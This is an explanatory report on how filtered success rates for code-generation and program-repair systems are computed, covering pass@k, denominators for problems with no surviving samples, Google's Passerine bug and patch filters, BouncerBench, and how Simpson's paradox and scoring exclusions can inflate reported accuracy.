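Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct, even if the wrong samples look just as good. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of a system in which an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best sample. Codex-S, their version of Codex with further training, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample and 77.5% when the oracle picked from 100. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token instead solved 44.5%, a gain over one sample about a sixth as large as the oracle's.

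*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) varied the quality of the picker, the method used to choose one answer from several, while keeping the answers the same. It used 512 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each from a small language model.

| How one of the 32 answers is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
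| Verifier that is always right | 77.2% |
| Verifier with 10% of its verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Verifier with 30% reversed | 28.7% |
| Verifier with 50% reversed | 21.1% |
| Verifier that checks only the format | 21.3% |

The perfect verifier reaches exactly pass@32. Reversing one verdict in ten lowers the score by 24 percentage points, because most of the answers are wrong and even a small error rate lets many of them through. Pass@k is thus a realistic figure for someone who can check every sample reliably, for example with a complete test suite, and an upper limit for anyone else. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) also separates generation, which determines which solutions are available, from verification, which determines which one the system returns.

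Some papers, including *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), call pass@k "coverage". Pass@k is different from the share of tasks for which a system releases an output.

### Filtered pass@k in the Codex paper

Each of the 5,000 test problems in the APPS benchmark includes three input and output examples in its description. The tests that decide whether a program is correct are hidden, as is usual in programming contests. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept those that passed the three examples. They called the share of the remaining programs that passed the full set of tests "filtered pass@k".

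| Codex on APPS | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass@1 | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Raw pass@5 | 9.65% | 0.51% | 0.09% |
| Raw pass@100 | 20.20% | 2.04% | 1.05% |
| Raw pass@1000 | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |
| Filtered pass@1 | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |
| Filtered pass@5 | 24.52% | 3.23% | 3.08% |

On introductory problems, a single program that had passed the examples succeeded more often than an oracle's pick from 100 unfiltered programs. Its success rate was also 91% of raw pass@1000, so filtering with three simple tests achieved most of what an oracle could by choosing among 1,000 programs.

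The same model produced both the 4.14% raw score and the 22.78% filtered score, so the rise doesn't mean that it wrote better programs. The filtered score needs 1,000 programs per problem, while the raw score needs one. The k in filtered pass@k counts only the programs submitted after filtering, so filtered pass@1 doesn't count the other 999. The gap is also somewhat too wide, because Chen and colleagues used one sampling temperature, the setting that controls how varied the samples are, for every value of k. They note that a lower temperature could have improved raw pass@1.

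### Does a problem with no surviving sample count?

Suppose a system generates ten samples for each of three problems, and a filter releases some of them.

| Problem | Correct, out of 10 | Released | Correct and released |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator could report any of five success rates.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, without the filter | (0.6 + 0.1 + 0) ÷ 3 | 0.23 |
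| Filtered rate, C dropped | (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 | 0.75 |
| Filtered rate, C counted as a failure | (1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3 | 0.50 |
| Correct share of released samples | 5 ÷ 6 | 0.83 |
| Chance that an original sample is correct and released | 5 ÷ 30 | 0.17 |

The two middle averages differ only in their denominator, which is the two problems with survivors for 0.75 and all three problems for 0.50. If the system shows a user one randomly chosen survivor for each problem that has any, 0.75 is the filtered success rate and 0.50 is the yield. The yield is the filtered success rate multiplied by coverage: 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.50.

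The 0.83 is higher than the 0.75 because every released sample counts equally, and the easier problem, A, has twice as many as B. The 0.17 applies to a system that generates only one sample per problem and then filters it. It is below pass@1 because the filter withheld two of A's correct samples. The 0.50 is higher than pass@1 because the system had ten attempts at each problem.

Pass@10 for these problems is 0.67, since A and B each have at least one correct sample. C has none, so no filter can raise the rate above 0.67 if C counts as a failure. With C dropped, the rate is 0.75, which is more than an oracle could achieve on all three problems. If a paper doesn't state its denominator, a filtered score above pass@k for the whole pool of samples shows that the evaluator dropped problems. A score below it could come from either dropping problems or counting them as failures.

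Chen and colleagues don't say how they scored problems where no program passed the examples. They write only that they kept programs that passed "if such solutions exist". All six of their filtered scores are below raw pass@1000 in the same column, which is consistent with counting these problems as failures. The paper doesn't give the number of problems with at least one passing program, so they could have dropped the rest instead. But the model solved only 3.23% of competition problems in 1,000 attempts, so many of those problems probably had no program that passed even the examples, and dropping them would probably have raised the filtered score well above 3.08%. "If such solutions exist" could also mean that they kept all 1,000 programs when none passed. That would give the same scores as counting those problems as failures, since a program that fails the examples is wrong anyway.

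### How later systems treated empty problems

DeepMind used a clearer notation for AlphaCode, its 2022 system for programming contests. The n@k score is the share of problems solved when the system generates k samples per problem and submits at most n of them to the hidden tests. Codex's filtered pass@1 would be written 1@1000, which shows both the number of samples and the number of submissions. Pass@k is the special case k@k, in which the system submits every sample.

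AlphaCode's developers mostly allowed ten submissions per problem. The system removed the programs that failed the example tests, about 99% of the total. It could then group the rest by their behaviour on further inputs and submit one from each group, to avoid submitting near-copies. On about 10% of problems, no program passed the example tests. These problems count as failures, because the system submits only as many survivors as the limit allows, and a problem is solved only if a submission is correct.

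The denominator is harder to work out for PanGu-Coder, a code model from Huawei. In *PANGU-CODER*, Christopoulou, Lampouras and colleagues (2022) generated 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and kept those that passed the tests in the problem description. They could automatically extract tests from only 136 of the 164 descriptions, so they calculated both filtered and unfiltered scores on those 136 problems. Filtering raised pass@1 from 14.53% to 35.48%, and from 16.67% to 41.52% for a version with further training.

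These scores leave out 28 problems because there was no filter to apply, which is different from having a filter that rejects everything. Christopoulou and colleagues are open about the missing filter and report an unfiltered baseline for the same subset. The baseline matters because unfiltered pass@1 was 12.05% on all 164 problems but 25.16% on the 30 with type declarations, which served as another filter. They don't say what they did when all 200 programs failed the example tests. They also don't report raw pass@200 on the 136 problems, so we can't repeat the check that worked for Codex.

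Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Abstain and Validate*, state their denominator explicitly. They built two filters for a bug-repair system at Google: one language model decides which bugs the system should attempt, and a later stage checks each patch that it writes. Their measure, filtered success@k, uses the pass@k formula with two changes. For each bug, n′ and c′ replace n and c, where n′ is the number of repair attempts left after filtering and c′ is the number of those that are successful. The average then covers only B′, the set of bugs with at least one attempt left:

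filtered success@k = average over B′ of 1 − C(n′−c′, k) / C(n′, k)

The metric therefore excludes any bug with no surviving patch, whether the system never attempted the bug or the second filter rejected every patch. In the three-problem example, filtered success@1 is 0.75.

Cambronero and colleagues also calculated "(pass & validation)@k", which requires at least one of k patches to be both correct and accepted by the patch filter. Here k counts patches before filtering, whereas in filtered success@k it counts patches after filtering. So for the same samples and filter, (pass & validation)@1 across the three problems would be 0.17, while filtered success@1 would be 0.75.

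### When fewer than k samples survive

The formula needs at least k samples. Problem B has two survivors, so at k = 3 the formula divides by C(2, 3), which is zero. An evaluator who starts with 200 samples rarely has too few, but a strict filter makes this common. The definition of filtered success@k guarantees only that each bug has at least one survivor, and Cambronero and colleagues give no rule for larger k.

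When fewer than k samples survive the filter, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, treat the missing samples as wrong. This amounts to submitting every survivor. Problem B then scores 1 at k = 3, because one of its two survivors is correct. Problem C has no survivors, so it scores 0 and counts as a failure. But Wang and colleagues also describe their filtered score as a conditional probability, given that a program passes the public tests, and that probability is undefined when no program passes. They don't say explicitly which description takes priority.

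Christopoulou and colleagues did not report pass@10 with the test filter because many problems had fewer than ten programs left after filtering. The median problem had 155 programs left, so the median alone does not reveal this shortage.

An evaluator could also drop every problem with fewer than k surviving samples, but then the set of problems would shrink as k grows. In the example, only A would remain at k = 3, and no problems would remain at k = 5. The problems that remain at higher k are those with the most surviving samples, which are probably the easier ones, so the curve could rise even if the extra samples didn't help.

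Reusing ordinary pass@k code can cause a worse error. Such code often returns 1 whenever n − c is less than k, which is correct if n is at least k. Problem C has no survivors, so n′ − c′ is 0, which is less than 1, and the code would report C as solved.

| Rule | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Missing samples wrong, C a failure | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
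| Missing samples wrong, C dropped | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Problems with fewer than k survivors dropped | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Pass@k code reused without a check | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Small pools also give noisy estimates. B's score of 0.5 at k = 1 rests on two samples, and if the filter had rejected one of them, the score would have been 0 or 1. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) addresses a similar problem for unfiltered pass@k by using results from all the tasks to inform the estimate for each one. An evaluator could try this on filtered pools, but would still need to decide how to handle empty ones.

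Whether the filtered attempts are still independent depends on the filter. Example tests judge each program separately, so the attempts left are independent draws from the programs that pass. One version of Google's patch filter instead releases patches whose confidence score is in the top quarter or top tenth of all the patches for all the bugs. Whether it releases a given patch then depends on the other patches' scores, so the formula is only an approximation.

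### Why filtered curves flatten

In the table above, the unfiltered score keeps rising up to k = 5, but the filtered scores stop changing at k = 2. Codex followed the same pattern on introductory problems. When k rose from 1 to 5, its unfiltered score more than doubled, from 4.14% to 9.65%, but its filtered score rose only from 22.78% to 24.52%.

Much of the benefit of extra samples comes from replacing bad ones, and a good filter has already removed most of those. Sampling more than one survivor doesn't help if a problem's survivors are all correct, as with A, or all wrong. Only problems with a mixture, like B, can gain from more samples, and only until the evaluator has used all their survivors. Cambronero and colleagues saw their own curves flatten early and attributed this to the many patches that the filter rejects.

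Wang and colleagues describe the effect of filtering as a leftward shift of the pass@k curve. They tested a method in which a model writes many different plans before it writes code. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the method solved 77.0% of problems on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, using 200 unfiltered programs per problem. After filtering on the public tests, it needed 20 programs per problem to solve 77.1%. Filtering doesn't change the curve's final height if the filter never rejects a correct program and problems with no programs left count as failures. Public tests don't reject correct programs as long as the tests are right. But a language model that judges patches can reject every correct patch for a bug, which lowers the share of bugs the system can resolve.

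Generating more samples before filtering, instead of submitting more afterwards, can raise the score further, but an imperfect filter limits this too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analyses a verifier that accepts a correct sample with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. If the model is right with probability p, a sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = a + f(1 − p). Suppose the system generates N independent samples and returns one of the accepted ones at random, or nothing if there are none. Its chance of solving the task is

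(1 − (1 − s)^N) × a/s

The first factor is the chance that the system releases anything, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The second is the chance that a released sample is correct, and it doesn't depend on N. If p = 0.1, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, then a/s is 0.5. The chance of solving the task is 9% with one sample, 43% with ten and almost exactly 50% with 100, while pass@N goes from 10% to 65% to nearly 100%. An evaluator who drops the cases with no accepted sample would report 50% at every N and miss the improvement from 9% to 50%.

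The plateau depends on the task, so an average over many tasks can keep rising over a wide range of sample counts. AlphaCode's largest model solved 16.9% of its validation problems with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 samples, and 31.8% with ten chosen from a million.

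## What did filtering do to the success rate of Google's bug-repair system?

The strictest filters that Cambronero and colleagues tested raised the success rate of Google's bug-repair system from 11%, measured over all 174 bugs in the test, to 53%, measured over the 12 for which the system still had a patch to show. The repair agent and its patches were the same in both cases. If the system had shown developers one patch per bug, it would have fixed about 20 bugs without the filters and about six with them.

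### The agent and its two filters

Google's agent, Passerine, is a language model working in a loop. At each step it writes down its reasoning and takes one action, such as searching the code, editing a file or running a test. Cambronero and colleagues ran it 20 times on each of the 174 bugs, with at most 25 steps per run. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the success rates are for an agent from 2025.

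The first filter declines bugs before the agent starts, which also avoids running the agent on bugs it is unlikely to fix. A smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads only the bug report's title and description and predicts "success" or "failure". The filter declines any bug for which the model's probability of "success" is below 0.5.

The prompt for this prediction mattered a lot. Four of the researchers studied 50 other bugs and wrote guidelines on what makes a bug fixable, such as a clear problem, a precise location in the code and a small expected change. The filter raised the success rate on single attempts from 11.29% to 21.05% with these guidelines in the prompt, and to 16.81% without them. The reports that passed the filter averaged 1,239 characters, compared with 772 for the declined ones, and more of them mentioned the root directory of Google's code (31% against 12%). The filter therefore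 seems more likely to pass well-documented bugs, which may or may not be the most important ones.

The second filter checks each patch in four steps:

1. It builds the changed code, runs the tests that depend directly on it, and rejects any patch that fails.
2. It rejects the patch if the last test the agent ran was a failure.
3. A language model reads the bug report and the original versions of the files that the agent edited, then writes a specification of what a correct fix should do.
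4. A second call to the model compares the patch with the specification and the agent's test results, and decides whether the bug is fixed.

The operator can release every patch with a positive verdict. A stricter operator can rank patches by a confidence score, calculated from the probabilities of the words in the verdict, and release only the top quarter or tenth.

The specification can contain the same mistake as the patch. In one published example, a web link needed to point to a different page for certain test runs. The agent identified those runs by the wrong data field, the specification named the same wrong field, and the filter accepted the patch with a score of 0.60. A correct patch for another bug scored 0.65, only 0.05 higher.

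### Three sets of bugs

Cambronero and colleagues used a different definition of success for each set of bugs.

| Bugs | Number | A patch succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by people | 174 | it passes a hidden test that the original code failed |
| Null pointer exceptions | 198 | a code owner accepts it, or the researchers judge it correct |
| Reported by sanitizers | 50 | the researchers judge it equivalent to the known fix |

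A null pointer exception is a crash caused by a program trying to use an object that isn't there. Sanitizers are tools that watch a running program for faults such as memory errors. Bugs of both kinds come with detailed automatic reports, so Cambronero and colleagues treated them all as suitable for repair and tested only the patch filter on them. They tested both filters on the bugs that people had reported.

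For those bugs, passing the hidden test is weaker evidence than matching the developer's fix. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025), an earlier study of Passerine, found that the agent produced a test-passing patch for 25.6% of human-reported bugs but one equivalent to the developer's fix for only 17.9%. Cambronero and colleagues regard the test as a close proxy for correctness. If the earlier gap also applies to their 174 bugs, the true success rates are somewhat lower than published.

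### From 174 bugs to 12

The table shows the results for human-reported bugs as the filters became stricter. The expected fixes and yields are this report's calculations, not the paper's. They come from multiplying the paper's published rates by the number of bugs left, assuming the system shows one randomly chosen surviving patch for each bug.

| Filters | Bugs left | Coverage | Filtered success rate | Expected fixes | Yield |
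|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 100% | 11.29% | 19.6 | 11.3% |
| Bug filter | 38 | 22% | 21.05% | 8.0 | 4.6% |
| Bug filter, positive verdict | 33 | 19% | 29% | 9.6 | 5.5% |
| Bug filter, top quarter | 25 | 14% | 35% | 8.8 | 5.0% |
| Bug filter, top tenth | 12 | 7% | 53% | 6.4 | 3.7% |

The success rate rises at every stage, although the last figure is based on only 12 bugs. Filtering reduces the expected number of fixes by about two-thirds, but it reduces the number of bugs for which a developer would see a wrong patch, or the agent would have nothing to show, much more, from about 154 to fewer than six.

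The paper's diagram shows 39 bugs remaining after the first filter, but its other figures fit 38. Without filtering, at least one of the 20 attempts succeeded for 27.01% of bugs (47 of 174). After the bug filter, that share was 44.74% (17 of 38). The paper also reports a false positive rate of 16.5% for the filter, which matches 21 of the 127 bugs that the agent never fixed. Those 21 bugs and the 17 with a successful attempt add up to 38.

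The first filter therefore kept 17 of the 47 fixable bugs and declined the other 30. It did much better than chance, since a random selection of the same size, 38 bugs, would have included about ten fixable ones. But one attempt at each declined bug would have fixed about 11.6 bugs, more than the 8.0 expected from one attempt at each bug it kept.

Adding the patch filter at its most lenient setting raises the expected number of fixes from 8.0 to 9.6. The agent made 20 attempts at each bug, so removing wrong patches can leave a correct one to show. At stricter settings, the filter removes every correct patch for more bugs, and the expected number of fixes falls.

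Other patch filters can also raise or lower the success rate. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a comparison across ten repair tools that counted how often a tool's top-ranked patch was correct. A filter called PATCH-SIM reduced that count from 176 to 127, while one called PRISM increased it to 185. Rejecting a correct patch does little harm if an equivalent one is ranked next, but it can leave the bug unfixed if there is no other correct patch.

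### The paper's own count of what filtering loses

Cambronero and colleagues also report "(pass & validation)@1", the chance that a single attempt produces a correct and accepted patch. This chance doesn't improve when the filter discards bugs. They calculated it for the patch filter without the bug filter.

| Patch filter alone | Filtered success rate | Change in (pass & validation)@1 | Correct patches kept |
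|---|---|---|---|
| Positive verdict | 16% | −2 points | 54% |
| Top quarter | 21% | −4 points | 36% |
| Top tenth | 29% | −7 points | 16% |

The filtered success rate doubled from 14% with only the build and test checks to about 28% at the strictest setting. Over the same range, the chance of getting a correct patch through the filters fell by seven percentage points. If that chance started at the agent's unfiltered success rate of 11.29%, it ended at about 4%.

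The last column shows the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch for a bug passes the filter, averaged over bugs. At the strictest setting, the filter would withhold about five out of six correct patches.

The cutoff itself causes some of that loss. Of the patches that passed the build and test checks, 19% were correct, so a rule that releases only the top-scoring tenth can release at most about half of the correct patches, even with perfect scores. If the agent improved and most of its patches were correct, the same rule would still withhold nine out of ten.

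The size of the reported gain depends on the starting point. The difference between 11.29% and 53% is about 42 points, but the paper's abstract gives a combined gain of up to 39 points. Cambronero and colleagues give 29 points in the abstract published in the proceedings of ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference. The 39-point figure would fit a comparison with the 14% success rate after build and test checks, and the 29-point figure would fit a comparison with the bug filter alone, which has a success rate of about 24% after excluding runs that produced no patch.

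### How the quality of a filter determines the result

Bayes' rule gives the success rate after filtering from three numbers: the share of patches that are correct before filtering (*p*), the share of correct patches the filter keeps (*g*), and the share of wrong patches it keeps (*b*).

filtered success rate = *p* × *g* / (*p* × *g* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

In Google's test, 19% of the patches that passed the build and test checks were correct. Keeping only the patches that the model then approved raised this to about 30%, because the model approved 76% of the correct patches and 42% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 patches, the filter would keep about 144 of the 190 correct ones and 340 of the 810 wrong ones. This matches the precision of 0.3 that Cambronero and colleagues measured.

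Elsewhere, the paper reports a false positive rate of 28% for the filter instead of 42%. The 28% may also include wrong patches that the build and test checks had already removed. It can't be the right figure here, because it would give a success rate of 39%.

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds, the number of correct patches for each wrong one. Filtering multiplies the odds by *g*/*b*, which here is 0.76/0.42, or about 1.8. A filter would need a ratio of about 4.3 to raise the success rate from 19% to 50%.

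To raise the success rate much, a filter has to reject wrong patches as well as keep correct ones. Cambronero and colleagues also tried a version of the filter that judged the agent's whole run without first writing a specification. It kept every correct patch and 93% of the wrong ones. The ratio of those two shares was only about 1.1, and the success rate went from 19% to 20%.

Bayes' rule applies here to all patches pooled together, whereas filtered success@k averages over bugs. Keeping only patches with a positive verdict raised the pooled rate from 19% to 30%, but raised the average over bugs only from 14% to 16%. Most bugs never received a correct patch, and each of these counts as zero until the filter rejects its last patch, which removes the bug from the average. The stricter settings leave more bugs with no patches, which helps explain why they change the average so much more.

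The two filters work better together than either does alone because the bug filter raises the chance of success before the patch filter runs. Both take the bug report as input, so they could easily have rejected the same cases. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch may lead the patch filter to classify a bug as fixed, while the bug filter's decision depends only on the quality of the report.

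### Results on machine-reported bugs

For null pointer exceptions, the build and test checks alone gave a success rate of 0.38. Requiring a positive verdict as well added little, but releasing only the top quarter of patches raised the rate to 0.46, and releasing only the top tenth raised it to 0.62. These bugs came from a live deployment where the agent attempted each one at most five times. Code owners judged some of the patches, and the researchers, who had designed the filter, judged the rest.

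The sanitizer bugs came with a test that reproduced the fault, so the system could reject any patch that failed it. A patch that passed was correct half the time. Releasing only the top tenth of the passing patches raised the success rate to 62%, or 65% with the version that doesn't write a specification.

Showing developers more patches worked even better. With four patches that had passed the reproduction test, the chance that at least one was correct was 0.74, higher than with any of the additional filters at the same number of patches. But a developer then has to read up to four patches and recognise the correct one.

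The benefit of the extra filtering also varied with the type of bug. The largest group was 17 data races, in which parts of a program access the same data at the same time without proper coordination. For these, the success rate was 3.11 times the unfiltered rate with the reproduction test alone, and 3.04 times with the top-tenth filter added. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a patch can stop a data race by adding a lock and still be unacceptable to a developer, for example because the lock covers too much code. The other groups were smaller, several with only one or two bugs, so their results are weak evidence of where the filter works best.

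### The case for reporting the filtered rate

Cambronero and colleagues argue that a company should care as much about the success rate of the patches it shows developers as about the total number of bugs it fixes. A developer must review every patch before it enters Google's code. Reviewing bad patches takes time and can make developers distrust all automated changes.

This is a good reason to report the filtered rate, especially alongside the losses, as the paper does. But the study measured whether patches were correct, not review time or trust. So it can't show whether developers would prefer the strictest setting, with six expected fixes among 12 patches, or a more lenient one, with almost ten among 33.

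Google has continued to use filters of this kind. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed version of Passerine that declines some bugs, checks the patches for the rest, and sends developers at most one patch per bug. It groups identical patches and picks one from the largest group. In an offline test on 120 bugs, without the bug filter, the standard selection method had a precision of 0.31 for patches with a plausible fix. That is much closer to the results under the lenient settings in the earlier study than to 53%.

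Another Google system, FlowAgent, shows how many success rates one deployment can produce. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes how it repairs failing tests before developers submit their changes. Its filters are mostly fixed rules, such as skipping changes that touch more than 100 files and dropping a fix if the developer has already edited the code.

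| FlowAgent in use | Number of changes | Share with an applied fix |
|---|---|---|
| Had failing tests | 2,567,829 | 1.1% |
| Agent attempted a fix | 781,874 | 3.7% |
| Agent posted a fix | 295,508 | 9.7% |
| Developer previewed the fix | 65,069 | 43.9% |
| Developer applied the fix | 28,554 | 100% |

Each percentage uses the same 28,554 applied fixes. None of them measures the share of fixes that were correct, because developers never opened most of the posted ones. Before the launch, three experienced developers examined FlowAgent's results on 195 failures and judged 67% of the fixes correct.

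*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila and Tait, 2025) reports that engineers at Meta reviewed 80% of the fixes another repair agent generated over three months. They landed 31.5% of the fixes they reviewed, or 25.5% of all the fixes generated.

### The same kind of filters on public bugs

Google's bugs and code are private, but a public benchmark tests similar filters. *Is Your Automated Software Engineer Trustworthy?* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) introduces BouncerBench, which is built from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. The filters are an input bouncer, which must reject vague issues, and an output bouncer, which must reject wrong patches.

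Google's bug filter predicts whether a particular agent will succeed, while BouncerBench's input bouncer task uses human judgments of whether an issue is clear enough to attempt. A clear issue can still be too hard for the agent. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tests a third reason to decline by giving agents issues that someone has already fixed, where the right response is to leave the code unchanged.

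For the full test, Mathews and Nagappan used 642 issues, each with one patch picked at random from many systems' submissions. 237 patches were correct and 405 were wrong. The input bouncer, based on OpenAI's o4-mini, rejected 20 of the 103 vague issues and 22 clear ones. The output bouncer, OpenAI's Codex coding agent, then rejected 229 wrong patches and 38 correct ones. That left 191 correct patches and 142 wrong ones.

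The filtered success rate rose from 36.9% to 57.4%, while the yield fell from 36.9% to 29.8%. These filters removed about a fifth of the correct patches, a much smaller share than in Google's test. But the benchmark favored the first filter, because Mathews and Nagappan chose only wrong patches for the vague issues, so rejecting a vague issue could never remove a correct patch.

The final rate was higher than with Google's lenient filters mainly because more of the patches were correct before filtering. The next table applies Bayes' rule to three patch filters at both starting rates.

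| Patch filter | Correct kept | Wrong kept | Result from 19% correct | Result from 36.9% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, without a specification | 100% | 93% | 20% | 39% |
| Google, with a specification | 76% | 42% | 30% | 51% |
| BouncerBench, Codex | 83% | 39% | 33% | 55% |

Replacing Google's better filter with Codex would add only three or four points, while starting with the BouncerBench patches would add more than 20. These figures are approximate because a filter applied to different patches would not keep exactly the same shares. Codex also had an advantage over the other models in the benchmark because it could read the surrounding code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 were given only the issue and the patch, and each rejected fewer than 10% of the wrong patches.

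Mathews and Nagappan also applied both filters to the patches of individual coding agents. The success rate rose from 50.7% to 61.3% for Amazon Q and from 50.5% to 60.7% for OpenHands. Although these gains were similar, the filters removed 11.3% of Amazon Q's correct patches and 30.4% of OpenHands'. They think the difference may be due to patch length, which averaged 1,700 characters for Amazon Q and 54,100 for OpenHands. Their output filters tended to reject long patches more often, including correct ones.

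## Why can the filtered rate rise when the system has not improved?

A filtered success rate can rise because the system's outputs improved or because the release policy changed which tasks count. These causes can also work against each other. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a system on the same 1,000 tasks, 500 easy and 500 hard. Version 1 releases an output for every task. Version 2 withholds its outputs for 100 easy tasks and 450 hard ones.

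| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All released outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 450 of 500 right (90%) | 250 of 500 right (50%) | 700 of 1,000 right (70%) |
| Version 2 | 352 of 400 right (88%) | 24 of 50 right (48%) | 376 of 450 right (83.6%) |

Version 2 does slightly worse on both kinds of task, yet its filtered success rate is 13.6 points higher because hard tasks make up only a ninth of what it releases, compared with half of what version 1 releases. The yield falls from 70% to 37.6%.

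### Splitting the change into two parts

Demographers have the same problem when they compare death rates, because a country with an older population can have more deaths even if people of every age are healthier. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to divide the difference between two rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula. To apply it here, write *w* for a group's share of the released outputs and *r* for its success rate, with 1 and 2 for the two versions:

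mix term = sum over groups of (*w*₂ − *w*₁) × (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/2

within-group term = sum over groups of (*r*₂ − *r*₁) × (*w*₁ + *w*₂)/2

The two terms add up to the whole change.

| Group | Share of released outputs | Success rate | Mix term | Within-group term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% → 88.9% | 90% → 88% | +34.6 points | −1.4 points |
| Hard | 50% → 11.1% | 50% → 48% | −19.1 points | −0.6 points |
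| Total | | | +15.6 points | −2.0 points |

The mix term is the change that would have occurred if the groups' shares had moved but each group had kept its average success rate. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* uses the formula to separate changes in mothers' ages and in multiple births from changes in risk within those groups.

The formula uses only shares and rates, so a reader can apply it to a published table without the individual results. It requires a success rate for every group in both versions, so it wouldn't work if version 2 released no hard tasks, because that group would have no success rate in version 2.

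The result also depends on how the evaluator draws the groups, because easy tasks vary in difficulty and a release policy can select among them too. If version 2's policy is any better than a no-skill filter at choosing which easy outputs to release, version 2's accuracy on all 500 easy tasks must be below 88%. In that case, the within-group term understates how much worse the outputs became.

### Simpson's paradox

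Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, although Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule had noticed it about fifty years earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when someone divides a population into groups. In early data on Covid-19, for example, a larger share of people known to be infected died in Italy than in China, but the share was larger in China within every age group.

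An overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so version 2's rate must lie between 48% and 88%. It exceeds version 1's 70% when easy tasks make up more than 55% of what version 2 releases. If both versions released the same mix of tasks, the version that was worse in every group would also be worse overall.

The encyclopedia cites simulations in which the probability of a full reversal was at most 3%. Those simulations are a poor guide here because they drew their tables at random, whereas a release policy is supposed to favour tasks on which the system will succeed. A filtered rate can also mislead without a full reversal. If version 2 had improved by one point in each group, to 91% and 51%, its filtered success rate would have risen by 16.6 points, but only one of those points would have come from better outputs.

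### Where tasks leave the count

Benchmark builders remove some tasks during assembly. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that expert engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems in 2024 and kept 500, removing those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. For *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 30,526 questions from a puzzle website and kept 23,777. They dropped 4,054 because the person who posted the puzzle had never accepted an answer, and these probably include some that nobody could solve. Such exclusions apply to every model, so they don't favour a new version over an old one, but they do limit the kind of work the score covers.

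Developers sometimes make further exclusions themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified that omits 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions did not run reliably on the company's machines. GPT-5's score on all 500 could be from about 71% to 76%, depending on how it would have done on those 23.

The real effect of such exclusions is probably much smaller. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains in *SWE-bench Verified* that it leaves out 16 problems for similar reasons when it runs the benchmark. In theory this could change a score by up to 3.2 points. But at least one run on a public leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16, and leaving them out would change GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard score only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

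Filters can also remove tasks before the system attempts them, as Google's bug filter did, or after it has produced an output, as Google's patch filter did. Developers build these filters on purpose and can report their coverage.

Outputs dropped during scoring are easier to overlook, because few people think of a scoring script as a release policy. Many evaluators drop cases where the model refuses, runs out of time or gives a reply that the script can't read. Sharma and colleagues documented the effect when they tested nine models on 255 of their puzzles with a 600-second limit per call. With failed calls excluded, Kimi K3's accuracy was 65.0% and Grok 4.7's was 55.0%. The researchers then reran the failed calls and recovered 12 answers from Kimi and 26 from Grok, which lowered the scores to 62.9% and 50.6%. These figures imply that Kimi solved three of its 12 recovered puzzles and Grok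 four of its 26. Sharma and colleagues conclude that models time out on the puzzles they find hardest.

Some calls still failed after the reruns. The next table shows the published accuracy of five models, which excludes those calls, and what it would be if each failed call counted as wrong. The published figures in this table use a later set of reference answers, so they differ slightly from those above.

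| Model | Failed calls, out of 255 | Accuracy with failures excluded | Accuracy with failures counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 | 62.9% | 57.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 26 | 60.7% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 47.8% | 47.8% |

Changing the scoring rule alone moves GPT-5.6 Sol from third place to first and puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 ahead of Grok 4.7. The last column understates accuracy, since some failures were connection faults and the models would have solved a few of the missing puzzles. With only 255 puzzles, each accuracy figure is also uncertain by about six points either way.

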